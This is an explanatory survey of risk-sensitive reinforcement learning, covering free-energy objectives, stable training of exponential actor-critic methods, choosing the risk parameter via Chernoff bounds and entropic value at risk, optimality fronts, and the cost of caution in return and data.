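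In their gridworld and bandit experiments, Delétang and colleagues still found that behaviour became more cautious as β became more negative, so the rule can make a controller more careful. However, a designer cannot use it to determine how much a rare disaster counts. Its values are close to the free energy when the targets are nearly Gaussian, or when even the worst surprise is much smaller than 1/|β|. On the short route at β = −0.1, neither condition holds, because 1/|β| is 10 and a crash produces a surprise of about 27. A designer who cares about rare disasters should use the exponential rule or learn Z, and test the learner on skewed returns with a known free energy.

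Even with an exact rule, a learner can't account for a disaster until it has experienced one. Thoppe and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9 and β = −0.1. A safe action earns nothing, and a risky one earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a permanent loss of 10 per step. The risky action has a risk-neutral value of 0.92 and a nested risk-averse value of −47.6. The 1% outcome contributes more than 99% of the average of the exponentials. A learner that tries the action 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that outcome, and its estimate would then rise towards 10. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) proves that, in the hardest problems, the number of runs a learner needs with any algorithm grows exponentially with |β| times the largest possible return.

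## How are risk-sensitive neural controllers trained stably?

A table of values needs a separate entry for each state, which is impossible when the state is a camera image or a set of joint angles. Controllers for such tasks use neural networks, functions with many adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps along a gradient, the direction in which the objective improves fastest. The exponential in the free energy makes these gradients unstable. Researchers have found several remedies, but most also change what the controller learns.

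### How large the exponential gets

In CartPole, the standard pole-balancing task, the controller earns a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up. An untrained controller might last 20 steps and a good one 500. The corresponding values of exp(βR), where R is the return, are:

| β | R = 20 | R = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |
| −0.1 | 0.14 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 5 × 10²¹ |
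| 1 | 5 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10²¹⁷ |

Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which overflow above about 3 × 10³⁸ and round to zero below about 10⁻⁴⁵. At β = 1 or −1, a network therefore cannot store the exponential value function Z = exp(βV) of a good controller.

At β = −0.1, the network can represent Z but can hardly learn it. Outputs of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²² correspond to values of 230 and 507, but their squared difference is about 10⁻²⁰, so training does almost nothing to separate them. At β = 0.1, the errors are so large that a single update can ruin the network.

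Tabular learning can also be unstable. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained a tabular agent for 50,000 episodes on a 10-by-10 grid with a cliff. At β = −10, the estimates exploded and the agent never learned to reach its goal.

### The gradient of the free energy

Let θ be the parameters of the policy π, and let p(τ) be the probability of a complete run τ. The average inside the free energy F is

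E[exp(βR)] = Σ p(τ) exp(βR(τ))

Only p(τ) depends on θ. Its gradient is p(τ) ∇log p(τ), and the only parts of log p(τ) that depend on θ are the log-probabilities of the actions. Differentiating F = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] therefore gives

∇F = (1/β) E[exp(βR) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)] / E[exp(βR)]

A learner can estimate this by running the policy and weighting each run by exp(βR). When β is negative, the factor 1/β is also negative, so every run makes its own actions less likely. The controller still improves because bad runs reduce the probability of their actions more than good runs do.

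Suppose the delivery robot chooses between the short and the safe route with equal probability, at β = −0.1. A safe trip has a weight of 0.449, a successful short trip 0.368, and a crash 7.389. Until the first crash, the robot drifts towards the short route, because successful short trips have the smallest weight. One crash then outweighs sixteen safe trips, so the estimate is very noisy, though correct on average. Longer runs make it noisier, because good or bad luck at any step changes the weight on every action in the run.

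Granados and Pacheco derive a formula that works one step at a time. They start from V(s) = (1/β) log Σ π(a|s) exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the free energy after taking action a in state s. Differentiating gives two terms:

∇V(s) = (1/β) Σ ∇π(a|s) exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]) + Σ π*(a|s) ∇Q(s, a)

The first term is the effect of changing the policy in state s. The second is the effect of changing it in later states, averaged over the tilted policy π*(a|s) = π(a|s) exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]). The gradient of Q is an average of ∇V(s′) over tilted next-state probabilities. Substituting this into the second term repeatedly leaves only terms of the first kind, one for each state the tilted process visits.

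The difference Q − V is the advantage of an action. For β near zero, exp(β × advantage) is about 1 + β × advantage. The 1 has no effect because the action probabilities always sum to one, so this gives the ordinary policy gradient. When β is strongly negative, an action with a large disadvantage has an exponentially larger effect on the gradient. In the example, the exponentiated advantages are 1.23 for the short route and 0.77 for the safe one. Raising the probability of the short route by one percentage point lowers the free energy by about 0.046, although it raises the mean return by 0.005.

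The tilt also makes a risk-averse gradient give extra weight to states that follow bad luck or lead to it, as if the opponent from the KL formulation were choosing the transitions. A learner that samples the real environment rarely visits those states.

For a deterministic policy a = μ(s), the gradient is the average of ∇μ(s) ∇ₐQ(s, a) over the tilted states, where ∇ₐQ is the slope of Q with respect to the action. This gradient doesn't contain the exponentiated advantage, which removes one source of instability.

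### Exponential REINFORCE and actor-critic

REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient algorithms, plays a complete episode and then makes actions with high returns more likely. Noorani and colleagues replace the return with an exponential:

θ ← θ + αγᵗ (1/β) exp(βRₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The method drops the logarithm from the free-energy objective F and maximises (1/β) E[exp(βR)], which has the same best policy. However, this multiplies the gradient by exp(βF), so for negative β the gradient shrinks as the controller improves. In the CartPole experiment, a discount factor of 0.99 limits this shrinkage by keeping Rₜ, the discounted reward from step t onwards, below 100. At β = −0.1, the weight exp(βRₜ) therefore never falls below about 0.00005. The optimiser also rescales small gradients.

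Using Rₜ, the return from step t onward, instead of the whole return reduces the noise. Noorani and colleagues justify this by treating the rewards before step t as independent of what follows, but in general both depend on the state at step t. The shortcut therefore loses part of the extra weight given to states that follow low early rewards.

The exponential has a side benefit, which shows in its expansion:

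(1/β) exp(βR) = 1/β + R + (β/2)R² + …

Practitioners often subtract a baseline from the return to make REINFORCE less noisy, and the constant term 1/β has the same effect. Noorani and colleagues also count the higher-order terms as part of the baseline, but those terms depend on the action's outcome and make the objective risk-sensitive. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, plain REINFORCE failed to learn but succeeded with a conventional baseline. The exponential version succeeded at both β = −0.1 and β = 0.1, so risk aversion is unlikely to explain its success.

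The second algorithm is an actor-critic, in which a critic network estimates values and an actor network uses those estimates to improve the policy during the episode. The critic learns Z from the one-step target exp(βr + γ log Z(s′)), and the actor's update is proportional to the difference between this target and Z(s). The published formula divides the difference by |β|, which would reinforce bad actions when β is negative, so an implementation should divide by β instead.

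Noorani and colleagues present the critic's equation as an approximation for γ close to 1. It approximates the static objective, but it is exact for nested risk with the discount inside the free energy, so the critic learns a nested value.

On CartPole, the cautious actor-critic uses β = −0.001, which is a hundred times closer to zero than the value used for REINFORCE. Z then stays between 0.90 and 1, which a network can easily learn. But the controller is almost risk-neutral, since a standard deviation of 20 in the return lowers its value by only about 0.2.

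*Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) adapts soft actor-critic, a more modern actor-critic method that also rewards the policy for staying random. The paper states two approximations, one for γ near 1 and one for β near 0. The second replaces E[exp(βX)] with exp(βE[X]), which would remove all risk aversion if applied to the whole return.

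### Learning a pessimistic model

The KL formulation offers a way to avoid the exponential altogether. Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, train the opponent as a neural network. Their algorithm, rsVAC, repeats these steps:

1. Collect real experience, and fit networks that predict the next state and the reward as Gaussian distributions.
2. Train a second pair of Gaussian networks to make outcomes worse, with a KL penalty for departing from the first pair.
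3. Start from real states and generate imaginary one-step transitions with the second pair.
4. Train an ordinary actor-critic on the imaginary transitions, with the KL penalty added to the reward.

For positive β, the second pair makes outcomes better instead. In a test of the algorithm, an agent moves with random noise inside a square. Leaving through the bottom edge gives a reward that rises to 100 as the exit gets closer to a corner, while leaving through a side gives a penalty of 100. At β = −0.5, the pessimistic model learned to push the agent towards the sides, and most runs ended near the middle of the bottom edge. At β = 0.5, most runs ended close to a corner.

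When β is positive, steps 2 and 4 both raise the same objective. When β is negative, the model update lowers it while the policy update raises it, so the risk-averse version is not guaranteed to improve steadily, as Granados and colleagues acknowledge.

In the continuous experiments, they also left the KL terms out of the critic's reward because the terms made training unstable and seemed to have no effect on risk sensitivity. Omitting them changes the objective. On the short route at β = −0.1, the opponent's expected return without the KL penalty is −5.42, while the free energy is 3.30.

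For a Gaussian reward, omitting the KL penalty has the same effect as doubling β, because the penalty would have offset half of the opponent's reduction in the mean reward. In the simulated robot tasks, the reward in one region has noise with a standard deviation of 10. At β = −1, the critic should subtract 50 for each step there, but it subtracts 100. The controllers did learn to avoid such regions, but the nominal β is not a reliable measure of how cautious they are.

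The Gaussian networks are also a limitation, because a single Gaussian cannot represent the short route's separate 5% chance of a crash. As a result, at β = −0.1 it gives the mean-variance value of 6.36 instead of 3.30.

### A critic in the log domain

Granados and Pacheco's own algorithm, rsEAC, keeps the exponential but never stores it. The critic network outputs U(s, a), an estimate of log Z, so U/β is the value in ordinary units. The target is y = βr + γU(s′), and training minimises (exp(U) − exp(y))². Up to a constant, the gradient is

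exp(U) [exp(U) − exp(y)] ∇U

Factoring out the larger exponential gives exp(m) f ∇U, where m = U + max(U, y). The factor f has the same sign as U − y and magnitude 1 − exp(−|U − y|), so it is always between −1 and 1. Only exp(m) can overflow or vanish.

To control it, rsEAC subtracts a constant z from every value of m in a mini-batch, a small random sample of stored experience. The constant is the largest m in the batch when β is positive and the smallest when β is negative. rsEAC then clips m − z to a fixed range, from −5 to 5 in the robot experiments.

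Granados and Pacheco tested the log-domain critic on CartPole at β = −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, over 200,000 steps, with an ordinary deep Q-network for comparison. When a network learned Z directly, its outputs and gradients were almost zero for negative β and orders of magnitude too large for positive β. That network found an optimal policy at only one of the four settings, while the log-domain critic found one at all four. U/β was close to the deep Q-network's values.

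This is good evidence of numerical stability, but CartPole's dynamics are deterministic, so the test cannot show whether β produces the right amount of caution. On a pendulum with a noisy region, rsEAC avoided the noise at β = −1 and sought it at β = 1. Noorani's actor-critic learned poor policies at both settings, though these β values are far from the −0.001 that Noorani and colleagues used on CartPole.

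### What clipping does to rare disasters

Subtracting z only rescales the update for a batch, but clipping changes the relative weights of the samples. When β is negative, clipping limits the weights of the samples with the largest m, which come from the worst outcomes.

If a batch contains only trips on one route and β = −0.1, the smallest m belongs to a successful trip, so clipping limits a crash's weight to e⁵ (about 148) times that trip's weight. On the short route, the correct solution needs a ratio of only about 10, so the critic still settles at 3.30.

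On the third route from the earlier examples, one trip in a thousand returns −1,490 and the others return 10. The correct solution needs a ratio of about 1,000. With the limit at 148, the critic settles at about 8.4, close to the mean return, instead of −1,421, and so loses nearly all its risk aversion. It loses risk aversion to varying degrees whenever an outcome that dominates the free energy is rarer than about 1 in 150.

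Real batches mix many states, which can make the problem worse because the smallest m then comes from the state with the highest value. If every batch includes a state with a value above about 35, all samples from the short route reach the limit, and a crash gets hardly more weight than a success. The critic then settles at about 9.5, above even the mean return of 8.5.

How often this happens depends on β and on how much the values vary. Two states with predictable outcomes reach the limit when their values differ by about 2.5/|β|. Granados and Pacheco chose β from −0.05, −0.01 and −0.0025 for the robot tasks, so this difference was between 50 and 1,000.

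Using the largest m as the reference for negative β would preserve the weight of the worst outcomes within a batch, but it would also introduce a different bias by scaling down every batch that contains a disaster. A safer check is to train the critic on a small problem with a rare disaster and a known free energy, and measure how far the clipping range shifts its estimate.

The target also differs from the stated, undiscounted objective by applying a discount factor of 0.99 to the next value. As in Noorani's actor-critic, this makes the learned value nested.

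The actor update also departs from the exact gradient. It uses the deterministic formula but averages over states from stored experience instead of the tilted states, and it drops a term that is hard to estimate. Granados and Pacheco prove that small updates of this kind never make any state's value worse if the policy has separate parameters for each state. The proof does not cover neural networks, because they share parameters across states.

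### Penalising changes in value

Jia (2024), in *Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty*, avoids exponentials by letting the time step shrink. For a system with continuous random motion, he adds one term to the usual TD error:

(β/2) [V(s′) − V(s)]²

For negative β, this penalises every change in value along the run, whether upwards or downwards. The expansion of the exponential TD rule in the previous section also has a squared term, as well as cubic and higher ones. Over a short time Δt, random motion changes the value by an amount proportional to √Δt. The squared term is therefore proportional to Δt, like the reward, while the cubic and higher terms become negligible in comparison as Δt approaches zero.

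This simplification fails for sudden events such as crashes, because the size of the jump does not shrink with the time step. If Jia's update were applied to the short route, with the outcome treated as a single jump in value, the estimate would settle at 6.07 for β = −0.1, while the true value is 3.30. For β = −0.2, the estimate would have no fixed point and would fall without limit. The method therefore suits continuous disturbances, such as turbulence around an aircraft, better than sudden failures, such as a robot driving off a bridge.

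Jia also shows that adding the penalty to an ordinary policy gradient produces an error proportional to β. His example is a particle that moves randomly while the controller pulls it towards zero with strength φ. The reward is the particle's final position. If the particle starts at zero, its average final position is zero for every φ, but a stronger pull reduces the variance, so a risk-averse controller should increase φ. With φ = 1, β = −1 and a run of length 1, the true gradient is about 0.15. The ordinary formula with the penalty gives zero, so training would never increase φ.

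The missing part is the tilt in the states. Under the tilted distribution, the particle tends to be below zero, where a stronger pull raises its final position. Under the real distribution, it is equally likely to be above or below zero, so the effects of a stronger pull cancel. The rsEAC actor would also get a zero gradient here if its stored states came from the current policy, however accurate its critic was.

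Jia's solution is to learn the advantage of each action per unit of time, including the squared penalty in the TD error, and to choose actions with probabilities that increase exponentially with that advantage. The learner then needs no policy gradient and can use data collected under a different policy.

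## How much risk aversion should a designer choose?

Every method so far takes β as given, but a designer has to choose it, and its value has no direct meaning for safety. The delivery robot switches from the short route to the safe one when β falls below about −0.0195. The mean-variance formula puts the switch near −0.0234, so a designer who used it to set β to −0.021 would expect the short route and get the safe one. If the designer measures rewards in tens of points instead of single points, the true switch moves to −0.195, because the free energy depends on the units of reward.

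A designer can choose β by working backwards from a judgement about a single gamble. Suppose the designer would accept the short route only if the probability of a crash were below 1%. This threshold corresponds to a β of about −0.107. But the same β also determines the robot's choice in every other gamble. If a crash lost the robot 40 points instead of 20, it would accept the short route only when the probability of a crash was below about 0.11%, a threshold the designer may not agree with. A rule such as "at most one trip in a hundred may fail" doesn't correspond to any single β.

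### A bound on the probability of failure

A free energy does, however, limit how often the return can be very low. Let T be a threshold that counts as failure. When β is negative, exp(β(X − T)) is at least 1 if the return X is T or less, and it is positive otherwise. Its average is therefore at least as large as the probability of failure:

P(X ≤ T) ≤ E[exp(β(X − T))] = exp(−|β|(F(X; β) − T))

This is the Chernoff bound, which holds for every negative β and is informative whenever the free energy F is above the threshold T. For example, if F is 10 points above T at β = −0.5, the probability of failure is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%.

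Since every β gives a valid bound, the designer can use the one that gives the smallest. For the short route and a threshold of zero, the best choice is β = −0.075, which gives a bound of 67%, while the true probability is 5%. The bound is tighter for a sum of many small effects. Suppose the robot makes twenty trips on the short route, crashes are independent, and failure means a total of 80 or less, which requires at least four crashes. The best bound is 6.1%, at β = −0.052, and the true probability is 1.6%. Marthe and colleagues likewise expect the bound to be tighter in tasks with rich reward signals, in their 2025 paper on planning with free energies.

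### Entropic value at risk

A designer can also fix the probability and ask for the threshold. Setting the Chernoff bound equal to a level α and solving for T gives

T = F(X; β) − log(1/α)/|β|

The return falls to this level or below with probability at most α. The entropic value at risk, or EVaR, is the highest threshold that any β can give:

EVaR(X; α) = sup over β < 0 of { F(X; β) − log(1/α)/|β| }

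Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced the measure to a wide audience in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012). By construction it is never above the value at risk at the same level. It is never above the CVaR either, which follows from the variational identity. Let Q be the distribution that keeps only the worst fraction α of outcomes and rescales their probabilities. Its mean is the CVaR. Rescaling multiplies no probability by more than 1/α, so the KL divergence of Q from the original distribution is at most log(1/α). The identity puts the free energy at or below the mean of Q plus its KL penalty, so

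F(X; β) ≤ CVaR(X; α) + log(1/α)/|β|

Moving the last term to the left shows that no β can give a threshold above the CVaR. The CVaR is an average over the worst outcomes, and the value at risk is the best of those outcomes, so the CVaR is no higher than the value at risk.

*Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) describes EVaR without β, as the lowest mean return under any distribution whose KL divergence from the model is at most log(1/α). The opponent can choose any distribution within this fixed limit, and the limit determines the best β for the given returns. If all the returns double, the best β halves and the EVaR doubles, so the units of reward no longer affect the choice.

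For a Gaussian return with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, give a closed form, which for returns is μ − σ√(2 log(1/α)). The corresponding β is −√(2 log(1/α))/σ. So a confidence level does select a β, but the value depends on how much the return varies. The table compares the measures at the 10% level:

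| Return | Mean | Value at risk | CVaR | EVaR | Selected β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with the short route's mean and variance | 8.5 | 0.1 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −0.33 |
| Twenty independent trips on the short route | 170 | 140 | 111.7 | 89.8 | −0.048 |
| One trip on the short route | 8.5 | 10 | −5 | −16.6 | −0.17 |

EVaR approximates CVaR reasonably well in the first two rows and poorly in the third. The approximation is even worse for the route with a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning −1,490, which has a CVaR of −20 and an EVaR of about −790 at the 5% level.

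One advantage of the large gap is that EVaR at 5% differs between that route and the short one, while CVaR at 5% is the same for both. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti point out a related weakness of CVaR, which is that it doesn't change when outcomes outside the worst fraction improve, while EVaR generally improves with them. The exception is when a return's worst outcome has a probability of α or more. EVaR then equals the worst case, as it does for the short route at 5%.

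EVaR gives a valid safety guarantee even when it is a loose bound. If a robot's safety margin has an EVaR above zero at the 1% level, the margin is negative with probability at most 1%. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) makes this argument in terms of costs. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (2025) likewise treats an EVaR constraint as a conservative certificate for a CVaR constraint. However, a designer who relies on a loose bound may reject policies that are safe enough.

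### Planning for a confidence level

EVaR cannot be optimised one step at a time, but free energies can. Since EVaR is a maximum over β, a planner can exchange the order of the two maximisations:

max over π of EVaR(R; α) = sup over β < 0 of { max over π of F(R; β) − log(1/α)/|β| }

Here R is the return of policy π. The inner problem is ordinary free-energy planning. Hau and colleagues conclude that every policy that is optimal for EVaR is also optimal for the free energy at some β, so such a policy does not need to keep a running total of past rewards.

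The outer problem has only one variable but can have several local maxima, so Hau and colleagues search a grid of β values, spaced so that the term log(1/α)/|β| changes by a chosen amount d from one to the next. Moving from the ideal β to its less cautious neighbour can only raise the free energy, and it changes the other term by at most d, so the grid's best policy is within d of the optimum. With rewards that span one unit per step, a discount factor of 0.9 and a level of 1%, 76 values of β plus the worst case are enough for an accuracy of 0.1. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a form of Q-learning to extend the approach to undiscounted tasks with unknown transition probabilities.

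An EVaR confidence level is easier to explain than β, but it can mislead a designer who reads it as a CVaR level. CVaR favours the safe route over the short one at levels below 75%, while EVaR favours it at levels below about 99.7%. With EVaR, the robot therefore takes the short route only if the designer asks for almost no caution.

The gambling experiments of Su and colleagues show the same effect. At an EVaR level of 20%, which sounds only moderately cautious, the gambler never bets. At 40%, every run ends with a capital of either 1 or 7, and at 70% and 90%, some runs end in ruin.

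### The optimality front

Marthe and colleagues compute the best policy for every β in a range. They then choose among these policies by evaluating each one directly on the measure the designer cares about, such as the probability of failure or the CVaR, rather than relying on the bound.

This is feasible because small changes in β rarely change the best policy. A task of fixed length with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, each with finitely many possible returns. The average of exp(βR) for each policy is therefore a finite sum of exponentials in β. Two such sums can be equal at only finitely many values of β, unless they are equal everywhere. The best policy is thus piecewise constant in β, changing only at isolated values called breakpoints. Marthe and colleagues call the resulting list of policies and intervals the optimality front.

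The earlier two-step example gives a small front. The robot first takes either the ring road or the alley, where it gets stuck on 10% of runs. It then takes either the short route or the safe one.

| Range of β | Best plan | Mean return | Probability of a return of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0195 to 0 | Alley, short route | 9.65 | 14.5% |
| −0.062 to −0.0195 | Alley, safe route | 9.2 | 10% |
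| Below −0.062 | Ring road, safe route | 8 | 0% |

A designer who tolerates failure on 10% of runs can pick the second plan without considering β. At each breakpoint, the plan changes only one action in one state. Marthe and colleagues prove that this holds with probability one when the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn from continuous distributions.

The front can also omit the best plan for a given designer. In the example, the fourth plan, the ring road followed by the short route, fails 5% of the time and has a mean of 8.5. It is the best of the four for a designer who tolerates a 5% failure rate, but no risk-averse β selects it. The best plan on the front for that designer has a mean of only 8.

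### Finding the breakpoints

Marthe and colleagues calculate how far β can move before the best action could change. Searching a fine grid of β values would also find the breakpoints, but most of the computation would go to values that give the same policy.

Suppose that, at the current β, the free energy of the best action is higher than that of the runner-up by a lead L, and that the highest and lowest possible returns differ by D. Changing β by ε multiplies each term exp(βx) by exp(εx). The quantity βF for each action therefore shifts by an amount between ε times the lowest return and ε times the highest. The two actions start |β|L apart on this scale and can approach each other by at most εD. The same action must stay best until β has moved by at least

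|β|L/D

The search jumps this far, recalculates the lead and jumps again. At β = 0 the formula gives no jump, so Marthe and colleagues use a different inequality there, which allows a first jump of 8L/D².

For the two routes, D is 30 and the short route leads by 0.5 at β = 0, so the first jump is 0.0044. At β = −0.1 the safe route leads by 4.70, and the next jump is 0.016. The lead and the jumps shrink to zero as β approaches a breakpoint, so the search switches to a fixed minimum step. It can then miss a policy that is optimal only on an interval shorter than that step.

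The full algorithm, DOLFIN, works backwards from the last step of the task. At each earlier step it keeps the breakpoints it has already found. Between neighbouring breakpoints the later behaviour is fixed, so it can compute the distribution of the return for each current action and search that interval for new breakpoints.

In a test with two actions, the search located the breakpoint to within 0.01 using 22 evaluations of the free energy, while a plain grid would have needed 800. The computation required depends on the number of breakpoints. The proven upper limit on the number of breakpoints grows exponentially with the number of states and steps, but in random one-step problems the average rose only from 1.25 to 2.36 when the number of actions rose from 5 to 50.

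### A shop and a cliff

Marthe and colleagues tested the method on a shop that can stock up to ten units of one product. In each of ten periods, the shop chooses how many units to order and then faces random demand averaging five units. It earns 4 per sale and pays 1 per unit in storage, 2 per unit ordered and a fixed 3 per order. One run of DOLFIN produced a front of 20 policies.

The next table gives the probability that the total profit is at most a quarter or a half of the best achievable mean, together with the CVaR. The second row uses the β that minimises the Chernoff bound or, for the CVaR column, the β that maximises EVaR. In the last row, policies can also keep track of the profit so far.

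| Policy | At most a quarter of the best mean | At most half of the best mean | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.73 × 10⁻³ | 31.45 |
| Chosen by the bound | 2.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.28 × 10⁻³ | 32.28 |
| Best on the front | 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.26 × 10⁻³ | 32.54 |
| Unrestricted optimum | 6.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.85 × 10⁻⁴ | Not reported |

At the lower threshold, the shop fails about once in 9,000 runs under the risk-neutral policy and about once in 79,000 under the best policy on the front, a large improvement from changing a single parameter. But the best free-energy policy still fails about twenty times as often as the unrestricted optimum, which fails once in 1.6 million runs. Evaluating the policies directly also matters, because the policy chosen using the bound fails nearly twice as often as the best one on the front.

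Both advantages shrink for less extreme goals. At half of the best mean, the front reduces the risk-neutral failure rate by about 43%, and the policy chosen using the bound is almost as good. The CVaR improves by only about 3.5%, and we can't tell whether this is close to the best possible without an unrestricted CVaR optimum to compare it with.

Marthe and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the fact that the policies can't react to the profit so far. That is plausible, because a shop close to the threshold late in the run should order differently from one far above it, and translation invariance prevents a free-energy policy from making that distinction. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. A policy that ignores past profit could still be better than every policy on the front, like the missing plan in the two-step example.

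In the second test, an agent has 15 steps to cross a grid beside a cliff, and its moves sometimes go in a random direction. Falling gives a return of −0.5, and reaching the goal gives as much as 1, with more for arriving early. At β = 10 the agent walks along the edge, and at β = −5 it takes a longer way round. At β = −10, in some positions, it stays away from the cliff and doesn't try to reach the goal. A designer who made β as negative as possible for safety would therefore get an agent that sometimes doesn't attempt the task.

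Here the best policies on the front match the unrestricted optimum. They fall on 3.72% of runs, compared with 4.50% for the risk-neutral policy, and fail to reach the goal on 4.65%, compared with 4.84%. The running total is no help in this task because the agent receives no reward until the end. (One figure in these results must be wrong, since it gives a policy chosen by the bound a lower probability of falling, 3.38%, than the stated optimum.)

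Sparse rewards also make EVaR an unreliable guide for choosing β. At the 10% level, the policy with the best EVaR had a CVaR of −0.08, compared with 0.08 for the risk-neutral policy and 0.11 for the policy with the highest CVaR on the front. A designer who chose β by EVaR would therefore have given up expected return and still had a worse tail than under the risk-neutral policy.

Computing a front requires a known model with few enough states to list. For a neural controller, a designer can instead train at several values of β and measure how often each resulting controller fails in fresh tests. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) automates a similar search for a different tail-risk penalty. It adjusts the penalty's weight until a high-confidence bound on the probability of violating a constraint falls within a target range.

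## What does risk aversion cost in return and in data?

A risk-averse controller gets a lower average return than one that maximises expected return, and it usually needs more data to learn. Each effect can be negligible or very large, depending on β and the task.

### The loss of average return

The loss of return has a simple upper limit. Let R₀ be the return of a policy that maximises the mean, and compare it with a policy that maximises the free energy F at some negative β. The cautious policy's mean is at least its own free energy, which is at least the free energy of R₀. Caution therefore cannot lower the mean return by more than

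E[R₀] − F(R₀; β)

For β near zero, this limit is about (|β|/2) Var[R₀]. For the delivery robot's two routes at β = −0.1, the limit is 8.5 − 3.30 = 5.20 points, but the robot loses only 0.5 points by taking the safe route.

This reasoning assumes that both policies are exactly optimal for the environment they run in. Trained policies rarely are, so researchers have to measure the effect of risk aversion.

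Delétang and colleagues tested agents trained by the sigmoid rule in a small gridworld. The agent has 25 steps to collect a reward of 1, and loses a point for every step it spends in water. On half the steps, wind pushes it one square in a random direction. They trained one agent at each of five values of β, evenly spaced from −0.8 to 0.8, and computed the average return and the share of time in the water from 1,000 test runs.

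The risk-neutral agent had the highest average return, and time in the water rose steadily with β. Risk-seeking agents walked beside the water, the risk-neutral agent took a middle path, and risk-averse agents took the longest route. At β = −0.8, the agent spent less time in the water but did not always reach the goal, so its return was slightly lower. At that setting, the sigmoid rule gives a one-point bad surprise about 2.2 times the weight of a one-point good one, so the effect doesn't require an extreme setting.

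The reward in this task already includes a penalty for water. If the designer thinks a step in the water is worse than −1, they could increase the penalty, and a risk-neutral agent would probably then keep its distance too. The experiment doesn't compare risk aversion with a larger penalty, so it cannot show which loses less return for the same reduction in violations.

### What a trained agent will pay for certainty

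Delétang and colleagues also measured how much average reward an agent gives up to avoid a gamble. Their agents chose between two arms of a slot machine for twenty rounds. One arm always paid the same amount, and the other paid an amount drawn from a Gaussian with a variance of 0.5. The fixed payment and the risky arm's mean changed between episodes, so the agents had to use their memory to learn them during play.

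In the last round, only one payment remains, so for an agent that knows the risky arm's mean μ, that arm's free energy is μ + β/4. At β = −1, the agent should therefore accept a guaranteed payment up to 0.25 below the mean. As β rose from −1 to 1, the guaranteed payment that trained agents treated as equal to the risky arm mostly shifted from below the arm's mean to above it, as predicted. The agent at β = 0 was slightly risk-averse, which Delétang and colleagues attribute to noisy exploration in training.

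They could not explain why, at β = −1 and −0.5, the agents sometimes chose one arm and sometimes the other over a large range of payments, in proportions that seemed to depend only on the risky arm. They hypothesise that a risk-averse agent treats its environment as an adversary, and that being unpredictable can help against an adversary.

This seems doubtful, because randomising between two actions never improves the free energy. The agents also always picked the action with the highest estimated value, so the variation probably came from differences in what they had seen earlier in the episode. An agent that gets two low rewards from the risky arm may abandon it, while one that gets higher rewards keeps playing it. This explanation is also a guess, but it doesn't involve an adversary.

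### Simulated robots

In the square-room test of rsVAC, the algorithm that trains a pessimistic model, the risk-averse agent gave up a large part of the available reward on successful runs. The exits nearest a corner give the highest reward but carry the greatest risk of hitting a side wall. Granados and colleagues divide the exits into three zones, worth up to 40 points, 40 to 80, and 80 to 100. At β = −0.5 (a setting of −2 in their paper, where the risk parameter is 1/β), the agent mostly left through the lowest-reward zone. A nearly risk-neutral agent mostly used the middle zone, and sometimes the highest.

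rsVAC and rsEAC (the algorithm with a log-domain critic) were also tested on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that is a standard test bed for robot control. The tasks include a pendulum on a cart and simulated animals that swim or run. In part of each track, the reward includes zero-mean Gaussian noise, usually with a standard deviation of 10. The measures were the average return and the share of steps in the noisy region. In the main comparisons, each algorithm trained for a million steps with ten random seeds, and every evaluation averaged 20 test episodes.

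Granados and colleagues found that rsVAC learned to avoid the noise on the pendulum, HalfCheetah and Swimmer tasks, with higher returns than three other risk-averse methods. The closest competitor, mean-variance policy iteration, also avoided the noise. Granados and Pacheco found that rsEAC avoided the noise on Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, and beat Noorani's exponential actor-critic on all three. Its returns were similar to those of mean-variance policy iteration on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, and higher on Ant. Both papers report these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

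These are good results for the algorithms, but they provide little evidence of how much return an agent loses by avoiding risk. The main comparisons include only risk-averse methods, so there is no risk-neutral return to measure the loss against. The tasks also let an agent avoid risk with almost no loss. The noise doesn't change the average reward, and Granados and Pacheco rewarded speed in both directions, so an agent could run the other way. A delivery robot, by contrast, might have to take a longer road to stay safe.

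Granados and Pacheco also tuned the risk sensitivity, β, for these tasks. For the values they tried, one step in noise with a standard deviation of 10 should lower the free energy by 0.125 to 2.5 points, so depending on β, the agent has a strong reason to turn round or hardly any.

### When caution raises the return

Some cautious agents achieve higher returns than risk-neutral ones. *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a risk term to SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns the value of the policy it is following. The term is unrelated to free energy. Across 50 random seeds, the cautious version had the highest return on a grid, a cliff and a rover task when uncertainty was low. In one low-uncertainty scenario, it also had 35% fewer failures than ordinary SARSA and 30% fewer than Q-learning.

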